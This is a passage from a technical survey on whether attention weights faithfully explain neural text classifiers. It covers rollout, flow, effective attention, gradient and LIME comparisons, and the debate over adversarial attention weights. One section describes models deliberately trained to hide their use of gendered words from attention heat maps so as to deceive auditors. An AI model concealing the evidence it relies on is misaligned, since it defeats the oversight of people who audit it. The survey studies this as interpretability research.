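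Each layer has several heads, which perform this calculation in parallel with their own versions of W_q, W_k and W_v. BERT Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so for a text of 128 tokens it computes 144 matrices of 16,384 weights each, or about 2.4 million in all.

Many transformer classifiers, such as LegalBERT, predict from the final hidden state of a special classification token. The usual heat map therefore shows this token's row of attention weights in a single layer, combined across heads. Averaging across heads can rank words differently from taking the maximum. Suppose one head gives "superb" 0.7 and "acting" 0.3, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.6, with the remaining 0.3 on a third word. Averaging ranks "acting" first, at 0.45 against 0.40, but taking the maximum ranks "superb" first, at 0.7 against 0.6.

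A further problem with the row from the last layer is that it weights hidden states that have already passed through all the earlier layers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that self-attention strongly mixes information from a token with information from its context. Each layer also adds its input to its output through a residual connection. The classification token can therefore keep information it collected in lower layers, and its row of weights in the last layer will not show where that information came from.

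Much of the best-known evidence about attention as explanation comes from pooling attention over LSTM states, not from transformers. Bao and colleagues used this design, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) in *Attention is not not Explanation*, and Jain and Wallace drew their main conclusions from it. Vashishth and colleagues tested pooling attention as well as BERT and a translation transformer, where shuffling the weights had a substantial effect. Results for pooling attention, which has one set of weights next to the classifier, may not hold for a transformer with weights spread over 144 heads.

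### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Both average the heads in each layer and account for the residual connection by mixing the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which links each token only to itself:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout then multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. For example, a two-layer model might read the classification token followed by "not good". In the first layer, "good" might put a weight of 0.8 on "not" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens put all their weight on themselves. In the second layer, the classification token might put a weight of 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on "not". In a heat map of the classification token's second-layer weights, "good" would appear nine times as important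 as "not".

After the adjustment for residual connections, the classification token gets 0.45 of its information from "good", 0.05 from "not" and 0.50 from itself. The first-layer state for "good" in turn comes 0.4 from "not" and 0.6 from "good". Rollout adds up the routes to each word:

"not": 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23

"good": 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27

The two words now have similar scores, which makes more sense for a negated phrase.

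Attention flow uses the same network of links but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow between the classification token and that word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest link, so the route to "not" through "good" carries 0.40, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.40. The direct route adds 0.05, for a total of 0.45. The score for "good" is also 0.45. Each word's score is calculated separately, so the scores do not have to sum to one.

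Abnar and Zuidema first tested the methods on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They compared the scores with gradients and with blank-out, which replaces one token at a time with a placeholder and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment, they compared the scores only with gradients. The table shows average rank correlations for the last layer.

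| Method | Verb number, blank-out | Verb number, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Tracing the weights back helped considerably on the verb-number task. Raw weights from the first layer did nearly as well against blank-out, at 0.69, probably because hidden states have had little chance to mix by then. On sentiment, the task closest to ordinary text classification, the scores from all three methods were almost unrelated to the gradients. That test used only 100 texts, and gradients are an imperfect measure of importance, but the result gives little reason to trust a rollout heat map of a film review.

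Rollout and flow scores also have no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether a word helps or misleads the model. In a sentence about an article on large systems, both methods gave relatively high scores to "article", which determines the verb, and to "systems", which could mislead the model. Neither method accounts for the value vectors. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution because the methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

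Flow also takes a lot of computation. By their estimate, doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16, compared with four for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) leaves flow out of its experiments for this reason. Its method calculates a relevance score for each head, combines it with gradients and removes negative contributions as it moves through the layers. The result is specific to a class, so the same text can have one heat map for "positive" and another for "negative".

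### Vector lengths and effective attention

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) account for vector size, which attention weights omit. They write a head's output as Σ_t α_{s,t} f(x_t), where α_{s,t} is the attention weight on token t and f(x_t) is the token's value vector after the head's final transformation. They then measure each token by the length of the product, ‖α_{s,t} f(x_t)‖, instead of by its weight.

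Accounting for vector length matters most for tokens with little meaning. BERT often gives large weights to commas, full stops and the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. In 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens usually contributed little because their vectors were short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. Putting a large weight on the separator seems to let a head add almost nothing.

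Frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors, although they did not have systematically lower weights. For tokens other than punctuation and special markers, the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06. Length typically varied by about 22% of the average, so the correction will often be modest for the words a reader cares about. A length has no sign, and it doesn't show whether the classifier uses information in the vector's direction. The study also examined a BERT model that had not been trained as a classifier.

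Effective attention starts from a different observation by Brunner and colleagues, that different weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, with one number each for simplicity. The weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give an average of 1.425. So do 0.765, 0.045 and 0.190, because the changes cancel:

0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0

In a real head, this is possible whenever the input has more tokens than each value vector has numbers. With V as the matrix of values, the attention matrix splits into two parts:

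A = A∥ + A⊥, where A∥V = 0

Only A⊥, the effective attention, affects the head's output. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention (0.10, 0.20 and 0.31). The third token has the smallest weight in the first set but the largest effective attention.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) calculated this remainder for BERT Base on five language tasks. In standard attention, the separator was one of the two most prominent kinds of token on four of the tasks. After the correction, it remained prominent only in sentiment classification, and more of the weight fell on nouns, verbs and pronouns. The classification token kept its weight, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had found that its contribution was generally small, so the two corrections can give different results for the same kind of token.

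Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention (A⊥) because it contains only the part of the attention weights that affects the output. But many sets of weights give the same output, and A⊥ is the one with the smallest sum of squares. The model multiplied its value vectors by the original weights, not A⊥. Effective weights can also be negative or greater than one, and a negative weight does not mean that a word counts against a class. Like vector lengths, they apply to a single head and to hidden states that already contain context.

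### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the need to repair attention weights. A developer who wants to know which words mattered can use methods that follow the whole computation from the words to the prediction, whereas attention weights describe only one point in it. These methods also have faults. For example, those that delete words depend on how the classifier responds to partial texts, which can be unpredictable.

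Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, made the comparison mathematically. They analysed a transformer with one layer and several heads, followed by a linear layer. It has no residual connections, and it classifies a text as positive if its score is above zero. With a single head, the score is

f(x) = Σ_t α_t W_ℓ v_t

where α_t comes from the classification token's row and W_ℓ is the final linear layer. Each token's exact contribution is α_t W_ℓ v_t, of which the heat map shows only α_t.

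The gradient of the score with respect to a token's vector is

α_t W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (α_t / √d) · W_ℓ(v_t − Σ_s α_s v_s) · W_kᵀ q

The first part is the effect of changing the token's value while its weight stays fixed. The second part arises because changing the token also changes its key, and so its weight. Both contain α_t, which helps explain why gradients and attention weights often correlate. If a token's value is close to the weighted average, the second part is almost zero. Taking the dot product of the first part with the token's vector then gives α_t W_ℓ v_t, the token's exact signed contribution.

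The simple model that LIME fits is linear. For long texts in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues show that its coefficient for a word is approximately

1.5 × (α_t W_ℓ v_t − α′_t W_ℓ v′_t)

The primed terms are the weight and value of the placeholder that LIME substitutes for a deleted word. The table shows three words with equal weights and invented values, assuming the placeholder's contribution is 0.04.

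| Word | Attention weight | W_ℓ v_t | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.30 | 2 | 0.84 |
| drags | 0.30 | −2 | −0.96 |
| film | 0.30 | 0 | −0.06 |

The heat map colours all three words alike. LIME separates praise from criticism and gives "film" almost no importance, because its value doesn't affect the final layer's output. In an example from the trained model, every method compared gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input marked it as negative. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" first.

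This model is a favourable case for attention in that it has a single layer, so each value vector depends only on the word and its position. Even so, the weights omit the sign and the effect of the final layer. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the link between gradients and attention may not hold in deeper models. Abnar and Zuidema measured a correlation of 0.09 for DistilBERT's last layer, which suggests that the link can largely disappear.

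## The dispute over alternative attention weights

A reader may take a heat map of attention weights to show that the darkest words caused the classifier's decision. Jain and Wallace reasoned that, if so, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction. They found that neither held consistently for pooling attention over an LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year, accepting the evidence on agreement but arguing that the experiments with altered weights proved much less than Jain and Wallace claimed in their title, *Attention is not Explanation*.

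The dispute centres on six two-class tasks. IMDB and SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) involve classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and SST consists of single sentences. AG News involves distinguishing world news from business news, and 20 Newsgroups involves distinguishing posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Diabetes and Anemia use hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. The model must identify patients with diabetes for Diabetes and distinguish chronic from acute anemia for Anemia.

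### Agreement with other importance measures

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how far the prediction moves. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (word pairs in the same order − word pairs in the opposite order) / all word pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure, given as a range where the two classes of a task have different averages. In the word-level encoder, each hidden state depends on a single word.

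| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, word-level encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank just over 68% of word pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups the share was between 54% and 57%, only slightly above the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

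Holding the weights fixed when computing gradients accounts for part of the gap between the two encoders. In leave-one-out, the model recomputes the weights after each deletion, and the figures for the LSTM were just as low. With the word-level encoder, the leave-one-out figures were about 0.375 higher on average.

Noise might also explain the low figures. A long review contains many words that hardly matter, and their order in each ranking may be close to random, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accept this flaw in the measure but reply that the same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. The attention ranking may still have the same few top words as the other rankings and differ only further down the list.

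Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the evidence convincing, but Neely, Schouten and colleagues later contested it in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). They compared attention with five newer importance measures, using an LSTM and DistilBERT. For DistilBERT they used rollout, which traces attention back to the input words. On IMDB, rollout had a τ of 0.13 with LIME and 0.18 with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank text to the real one. LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed with each other even less, at 0.105, so if low agreement disqualified attention, it would also disqualify LIME. Agreement was much higher between closely related methods, such as Integrated Gradients and another method built on it, at 0.55.

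An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Order in the Court* (2021), gives the underlying reason, which is that rank correlation can objectively measure an explanation's quality only if the true ranking is known. For ordinary text, it is not known. Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether explanations match their intuition, but this would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

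Their objection is strongest for transformers, because the methods agreed better with one another on the LSTM. Even without a true ranking, the leave-one-out figures show that an LSTM's heat map is a poor guide to which single words would change its prediction if deleted.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the second consequence, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights among the words and recomputed the prediction. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the output. For the film review containing "what a waste of time", which the model scored at 0.01, the median change was 0.006. In many other texts, too, one word held a large share of the weight, but shuffling changed the output little.

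Diabetes was an exception. When the model had classified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries almost determine the diagnosis, so the prediction changes when those words receive less weight.

They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would still give nearly the same prediction. With α for the original weights, α̃ for the alternative ones and ŷ for the predicted probability, the problem for two-class tasks is

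maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. The search often came close to this maximum, even when one word originally held most of the weight. In the "waste of time" review, it found weights that highlight "was" and still give a score of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either is misleading.

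Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights in a real model cannot vary this freely. An attention component uses the same parameters for every text, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. The search ignored those parameters and picked new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one number, the probability of a positive label. Its success does not show that any trained model would produce such weights.

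They also object that attention offers an explanation, which need not be the only one. Suppose a review contains "dreadful" and "boring", each with a class score of −3, and "film", with a score of 0. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively, give a total of −2.7. Swapping the weights of "dreadful" and "boring" leaves the total unchanged but makes "boring" the darkest word in the heat map instead of "dreadful". The second map doesn't make the first one false, because each is accurate for its own weights: the darkest word contributes −2.4 of the total in both.

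Jain and Wallace concede part of this in the revised version of their paper. They acknowledge that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention component itself, and that a prediction may have several good explanations, in which case they would want the model to highlight all of them. This amounts to asking for comprehensiveness, which a softmax may not provide because it can put nearly all its weight on one of two equally good words.

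The objection about detached weights is weaker against the shuffling experiment. Changing one quantity inside a model and observing the output is a reasonable way to measure that quantity's effect, even if the model would never produce the altered value. If shuffling the weights barely changes the prediction, then how the weight was distributed among the hidden states mattered little for that text. This is expected when context has spread the evidence across many hidden states.

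However, a small change in probability can correspond to a larger change in the class score. If shuffling the attention weights moves the output probability from 0.01 to 0.016, the score changes from −4.6 to −4.1, or by about 10%. This effect is strongest for probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the predictions for many film reviews lie.

### Uniform weights and random seeds

Altered weights reveal little about attention if a model can solve the task without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained the same LSTM with equal weights on all words and compared its F1 with the ordinary model's.

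| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that the experiments on the two news tasks, 20 Newsgroups and AG News, are no evidence against attention because attention made little difference to accuracy on them. It leaves both tasks out of its other tests but keeps SST as a borderline case. Attention's small effect on accuracy may also explain why attention correlated so weakly with gradients on 20 Newsgroups. However, attention made even less difference to accuracy on AG News, where it correlated with gradients about as well as on most tasks.

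The uniform-weights test is better evidence about the task than about any particular model. A network trained with uniform weights can learn hidden states that suit them, so its good score does not show that a network trained with attention ignores its own weights. The result also doesn't help someone who has to interpret a heat map from an AG News classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that attention does not explain a model's predictions when the model doesn't need it.

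They also measured how much attention weights vary without any attempt to alter them. They trained eight models from different random seeds, which set the starting values of the parameters, and compared the attention weights with the original model's. On SST the weights changed surprisingly little. On Diabetes, the weights for patients without the disease varied widely between seeds, so it is less remarkable that an adversarial search could find very different ones.

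Variation between seeds can also be a reason to doubt attention weights as explanations. A developer who trains the Diabetes model with two different seeds may get similar predictions but very different heat maps. Both maps could be right if the two models learned to rely on different words, but the developer cannot tell from the maps alone whether they did.

### A model trained to attend differently

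Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for the evidence they had found missing, a complete model that produces alternative weights with its own attention component. They trained a new model a to copy the predictions of the ordinary model b while moving its attention elsewhere. For each text, the loss is

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

When there are two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. The KL term grows as the new weights depart from the old, and because it is subtracted, a larger departure lowers the loss. Suppose the predictions differ by 0.020 and the KL term is 3. With λ = 0.001, the loss is 0.020 − 0.003 = 0.017. If the KL term can rise to 5 while the difference in predictions grows only to 0.021, the loss falls to 0.016, so training favors the change. One set of parameters has to produce the weights for every text,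 so the model cannot tailor them to each text separately.

The table shows the adversarial models with the highest F1 among those whose attention weights differed from the ordinary model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

| Task | λ | F1, ordinary model | F1, adversarial model | Difference in prediction (TVD) | Difference in attention (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
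| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Whole models can therefore have quite different attention weights and still predict about as well, as Jain and Wallace had supposed. Models trained only to copy the predictions, with λ set to zero, still differed in their predictions by 0.032 on SST and 0.011 on IMDB, so most of the small differences in the table are not due to attention.

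Larger values of λ pushed the weights almost as far apart as possible, and how much this harmed the predictions depended on the task. On IMDB, F1 was still 0.885 at a JSD of 0.691. On Diabetes, it fell to 0.643, well below the 0.706 that the LSTM reached with uniform weights. On SST, the predictions of a model with a JSD of 0.624 differed from the ordinary model's by only 0.036, barely more than those of a model trained just to copy them.

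Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the difference in prediction against the difference in attention. In their slides for the paper, they explain that if predictions deteriorate as soon as the weights change, attention is hard to manipulate and more likely to be faithful. In most of their curves, however, predictions changed little until the weights had changed a lot, which they accept as support for Jain and Wallace's position. The clearest exception was the group of patients with diabetes, for whom Jain and Wallace's shuffling of the weights had also changed the predictions.

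The curves also show that the search on individual texts exaggerated how far attention can change without changing the prediction. For the same difference in attention, the search changed predictions much less than the trained adversaries did. In an IMDB example, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search moved all the weight to one token, while the trained adversary spread its attention over several tokens with weights above 0.1. Both kept the ordinary model's prediction, a positive score above 0.998.

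### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler network

To test whether the ordinary weights contain information that the adversarial ones lack, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred both to another network. This network processes each word without access to its neighbours, then averages the results using weights fixed in advance for each text, in both training and testing. The table gives its F1 with four kinds of weights.

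| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-level network performed better on every task with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outperformed the full LSTM with uniform weights, though only by 0.002 on SST. Adversarial weights were much less useful on three of the four tasks, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about the relation between words and labels, and that the adversarial weights are not an equally good alternative.

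The exception is Anemia, where the adversarial weights did as well as the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive examples and to a few telltale words that are hard for an adversary to avoid. The adversarial weights also differed less from the ordinary ones than on the other tasks, with a JSD of 0.58 compared with 0.62 to 0.65. Uniform weights already reached 0.873, so bad weights could not do much harm.

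The adversaries in this test used λ = 0.001, a stronger push toward different attention than in the previous table. On Diabetes, the adversary scored only 0.690, so it no longer predicted as well as the ordinary model. The comparison is cleaner on IMDB, where the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905, level with the ordinary one, but the word-level network fell to 0.700 when it used the adversary's weights. An LSTM can thus predict as accurately as usual while its heat map highlights words that are of little use on their own. Ordinary training evidently produces more informative weights, but a model can be accurate without them.

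Attention weights can be useful to another network without being faithful to the LSTM that computed them. Weights that pick out "superb" and "dreadful" would help almost any sentiment classifier, but the LSTM may still have taken its evidence from context spread over all its hidden states, in which case its prediction would be the same with other weights. The test with the word-level network cannot detect this because it never changes anything in the LSTM.

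The weights could also encode the LSTM's predicted label, as an extractor's selections can, because the LSTM computes them after processing the whole text. The word-level network could then learn to decode the label. Nothing suggests that this happened here, and the learned weights probably do favour informative words, but a good F1 in this test is compatible with both possibilities. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about human users with an example of false highlights that improve people's decisions.

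### Training a model to hide the words it uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary moved attention away from wherever it had been. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose particular words and trained models to attend to them as little as possible while still using them. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)

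With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that gives these words half its attention and 0.001 for one that gives them a thousandth.

In one experiment, LSTM classifiers labelled short biographies as those of physicians or surgeons. The team had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a strong clue. The ordinary classifier was 96.4% accurate and put about 50% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Ms.". Without those words, accuracy was 93.3%. A classifier trained with the penalty put only 0.08% of its attention on the gendered words but was also 96.4% accurate, so it must still have used them.

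Three graduate students then looked at 50 examples from each model, with the words highlighted according to their attention weights. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of those from a model trained with the penalty. They rated the trustworthiness of the second model's deceptive highlights at 2.67 on a four-point scale, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary model's. Highlights from a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss scored 1.00, the lowest possible, because they mostly fell on a single uninformative word.

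To find out how models stayed accurate while giving the relevant words so little attention, Pruthi and colleagues used a simpler task, in which pronouns alone determined the label. When they set the attention on the pronouns to zero in a trained LSTM, it still classified more than 99% of texts correctly, because neighbouring hidden states carried the information. In a model without context, the same change reduced accuracy to about 50%. That model had stayed accurate during training by making the pronouns' vectors longer to offset their tiny weights.

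The deception sometimes reduced accuracy. When the chosen words made up an entire film-review sentence, which was followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, while BERT's barely fell.

These models compute the misleading weights themselves, so the complaint about detached weights does not apply. The experiments show that attention can conceal the information a model uses, which matters most when a developer has a motive to mislead an auditor. But ordinary training does not penalize a model for attending to important words, so the experiments do not show that the resulting weights are misleading.

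### What alternative weights can prove

The argument from uniqueness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg made this assumption explicit and identified it behind Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models. They identified a similar assumption about individual decisions behind Jain and Wallace's search.

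The assumption is false in general, because two classifiers can make the same predictions by relying on different words. If "dreadful" and "boring" always occur together in the reviews, for example, one classifier can rely on "dreadful" and another on "boring" and their predictions will be identical. Faithful explanations of these classifiers must differ, so finding a model with other weights and the same predictions does not prove that the first model's weights are unfaithful.

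The existence of alternative weights that give the same prediction does rule out a stronger claim that readers often take from a heat map, that the model could not have reached its prediction without attending as it did. Jain and Wallace put their conclusion roughly this way in their closing discussion. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that requiring a unique explanation makes sense for someone who wants to understand how a model links its inputs to its output, and that their own adversarial models should worry anyone who expects attention to supply the one true account. They consider the requirement misplaced if an explanation only has to be a plausible reason for the prediction. That defence is of little use to a developer who is looking for a shortcut such as "3 out of 10" and needs to know what the model used.

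The "waste of time" review gives a reason to distrust attention weights, because it suggests that a word's hidden state can contain evidence from other words. The word "was" expresses no opinion, so if putting most of the weight on its hidden state yields the same negative prediction, that state must contain evidence from elsewhere in the review. A large weight on the hidden state at "waste" may then also reflect evidence from other words. The existence of two heat maps is not itself the reason for distrust. In a model without context, alternative weights that preserve the prediction would more often point to other words that are themselves evidence.

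*On Identifiability in Transformers* showed that in self-attention on long texts, many sets of weights give exactly the same output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a correction that selects one of these sets and, unlike effective attention, keeps the weights as probabilities. This removes the ambiguity but does not show which words supplied the evidence in the vectors being averaged.

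Later work has not settled the dispute. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had definitive theoretical support. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against any single verdict on attention because their results differed so much between tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes them as treating attention as one hypothesis about the model that should be tested.

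Some researchers now do this by intervening on the text or the weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts the argument that attention is one explanation among several for a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case. It then removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks whether the predictions change, which is much better support than the argument alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes Jain and Wallace's results to show that an observed attention pattern may not be necessary, and recommends altering heads to find out which matter. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models that generate text. It first confirms that an intervention has redistributed 16% to 24%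 of the attention, then tests whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

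## How task and architecture decide whether attention weights matter

In Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the attention weights barely changed many film-review predictions but often changed the diagnosis for patients with diabetes. Other experiments link such differences to the network and the task. Attention weights matter less when the network has already spread each word's information over many hidden states, and more when they supply information that the classifier cannot get otherwise.

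### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured how many attention weights they had to remove before a classifier's decision changed. They set the chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the final classification layer. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. The hidden states stayed the same, so the test checks whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly, which is a lower standard than ranking the words correctly.

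The classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings for reviews from IMDB (ten levels), Amazon and Yelp (five levels each). Flat models averaged the hidden states of all the words in a text. Hierarchical models averaged words into sentence vectors and then sentence vectors into a text vector. In these models, Serrano and Smith removed weights only at the sentence level. They also varied how much context each hidden state could contain. A recurrent encoder covered the whole text, a convolutional encoder covered at most two neighbouring words (or sentences) on either side, and some models had no encoder.

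Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but often only slightly. Even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in their effects was often close to zero. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, although attention in these models was typically spread over ten sentences or fewer. This is not necessarily a fault in attention, because a question about sport may mention the sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

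Serrano and Smith therefore removed attention weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the decision changed. They repeated this with three other rankings: random, by gradient, and by gradient multiplied by attention weight. The gradient measures how quickly the predicted class's probability rises as an attention weight increases. If a ranking is good, the decision should change after few removals.

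The rankings can differ. For example, suppose a classifier labels a review positive when the weighted sum of the class scores is above zero.

| Hidden state at | Attention weight | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| drags | 0.5 | −1 |
| superb | 0.3 | 3 |
| moving | 0.2 | 2 |

The total is −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the label is positive. If we remove words in order of attention, "drags" goes first, which raises the total to (0.9 + 0.4) / 0.5 = 2.6. Removing "superb" next leaves "moving", with a total of 2, and the label is still positive. The gradient ranking follows the class scores, so "superb" goes first. The total falls to (−0.5 + 0.4) / 0.7 = −0.14, and the label changes after one removal.

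In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The attention ranking often needed fewer removals than the random ranking, so the weights contained some information about importance.

This test puts attention at a disadvantage because attention weights have no sign. In the example, "drags" influenced the score, but away from a positive label. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a looser definition of importance would count influence towards any class. However, someone who reads a heat map as the reasons for a positive label needs the stricter definition.

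Flat models with recurrent encoders often kept the same decision until a large share of the hidden states had been removed, even though they averaged over hundreds of words. Decisions changed after far fewer removals in models with convolutional encoders, and after fewer still in models without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, ranking words by attention generally worked at least as well as ranking them by gradients. These differences suggest that recurrent encoders copy the evidence from a few words into many hidden states.

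Random removal also changed decisions faster in models without an encoder, so part of the effect arises because their decisions were easier to overturn in any order. These models were also less accurate. On IMDB, the flat model's accuracy was 49.1% with a recurrent encoder, 48.2% with a convolutional encoder and 45.4% without an encoder.

### Pooling attention as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues offered a different explanation, which depends on whether the task involves one text or two. They argue that pooling attention over a single text is really a gate, a component that scales a signal up or down. They start from a general formula for gates:

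output = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here f(X) is the signal, σ turns the scores g(X) into numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Pooling attention fits this form if f leaves the hidden states unchanged, g computes the attention scores, and a softmax replaces σ. The model then adds up the scaled hidden states.

The same reduction does not work when the weights also depend on another text. In natural language inference, a model receives a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The attention score for premise word i is

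s_i = q · tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 h_hyp)

where h_hyp is the final hidden state of the hypothesis. Take the premise "A man plays guitar outdoors". The model might give "guitar" the highest weight if the hypothesis is "A man is making music", and "outdoors" if it is "A man is in his kitchen". In translation, the weights similarly depend on what the model has translated so far.

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights over a single text do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. Their proof that these weights act as a gate does not establish this, because a gate can determine exactly what a classifier uses. The mask in an extract-then-predict model is also a gate, and it keeps unselected words from reaching the predictor directly.

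The same formula can also produce weights of very different quality. Serrano and Smith used the same pooling attention in their recurrent models and in their models without an encoder, but the weights were much better guides to importance in the models without an encoder. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier that often gave its highest weight to an irrelevant segment. The same classifier could have had weights that were right every time, with no loss of accuracy, but training did not produce them.

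Replacing σ with a softmax is also a bigger change than it appears in the proof. An ordinary gate scales each score separately, whereas a softmax makes each word's weight depend on the scores of all the other words too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the weights explain a prediction.

### What happens when the weights change

Vashishth and colleagues compared learned attention weights with uniform ones, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done, but also tried imposing uniform weights only after training. The table gives the score with learned weights and the change in points for each alternative. Scores are accuracy, except for Multi30k, an English–German translation task scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

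| Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
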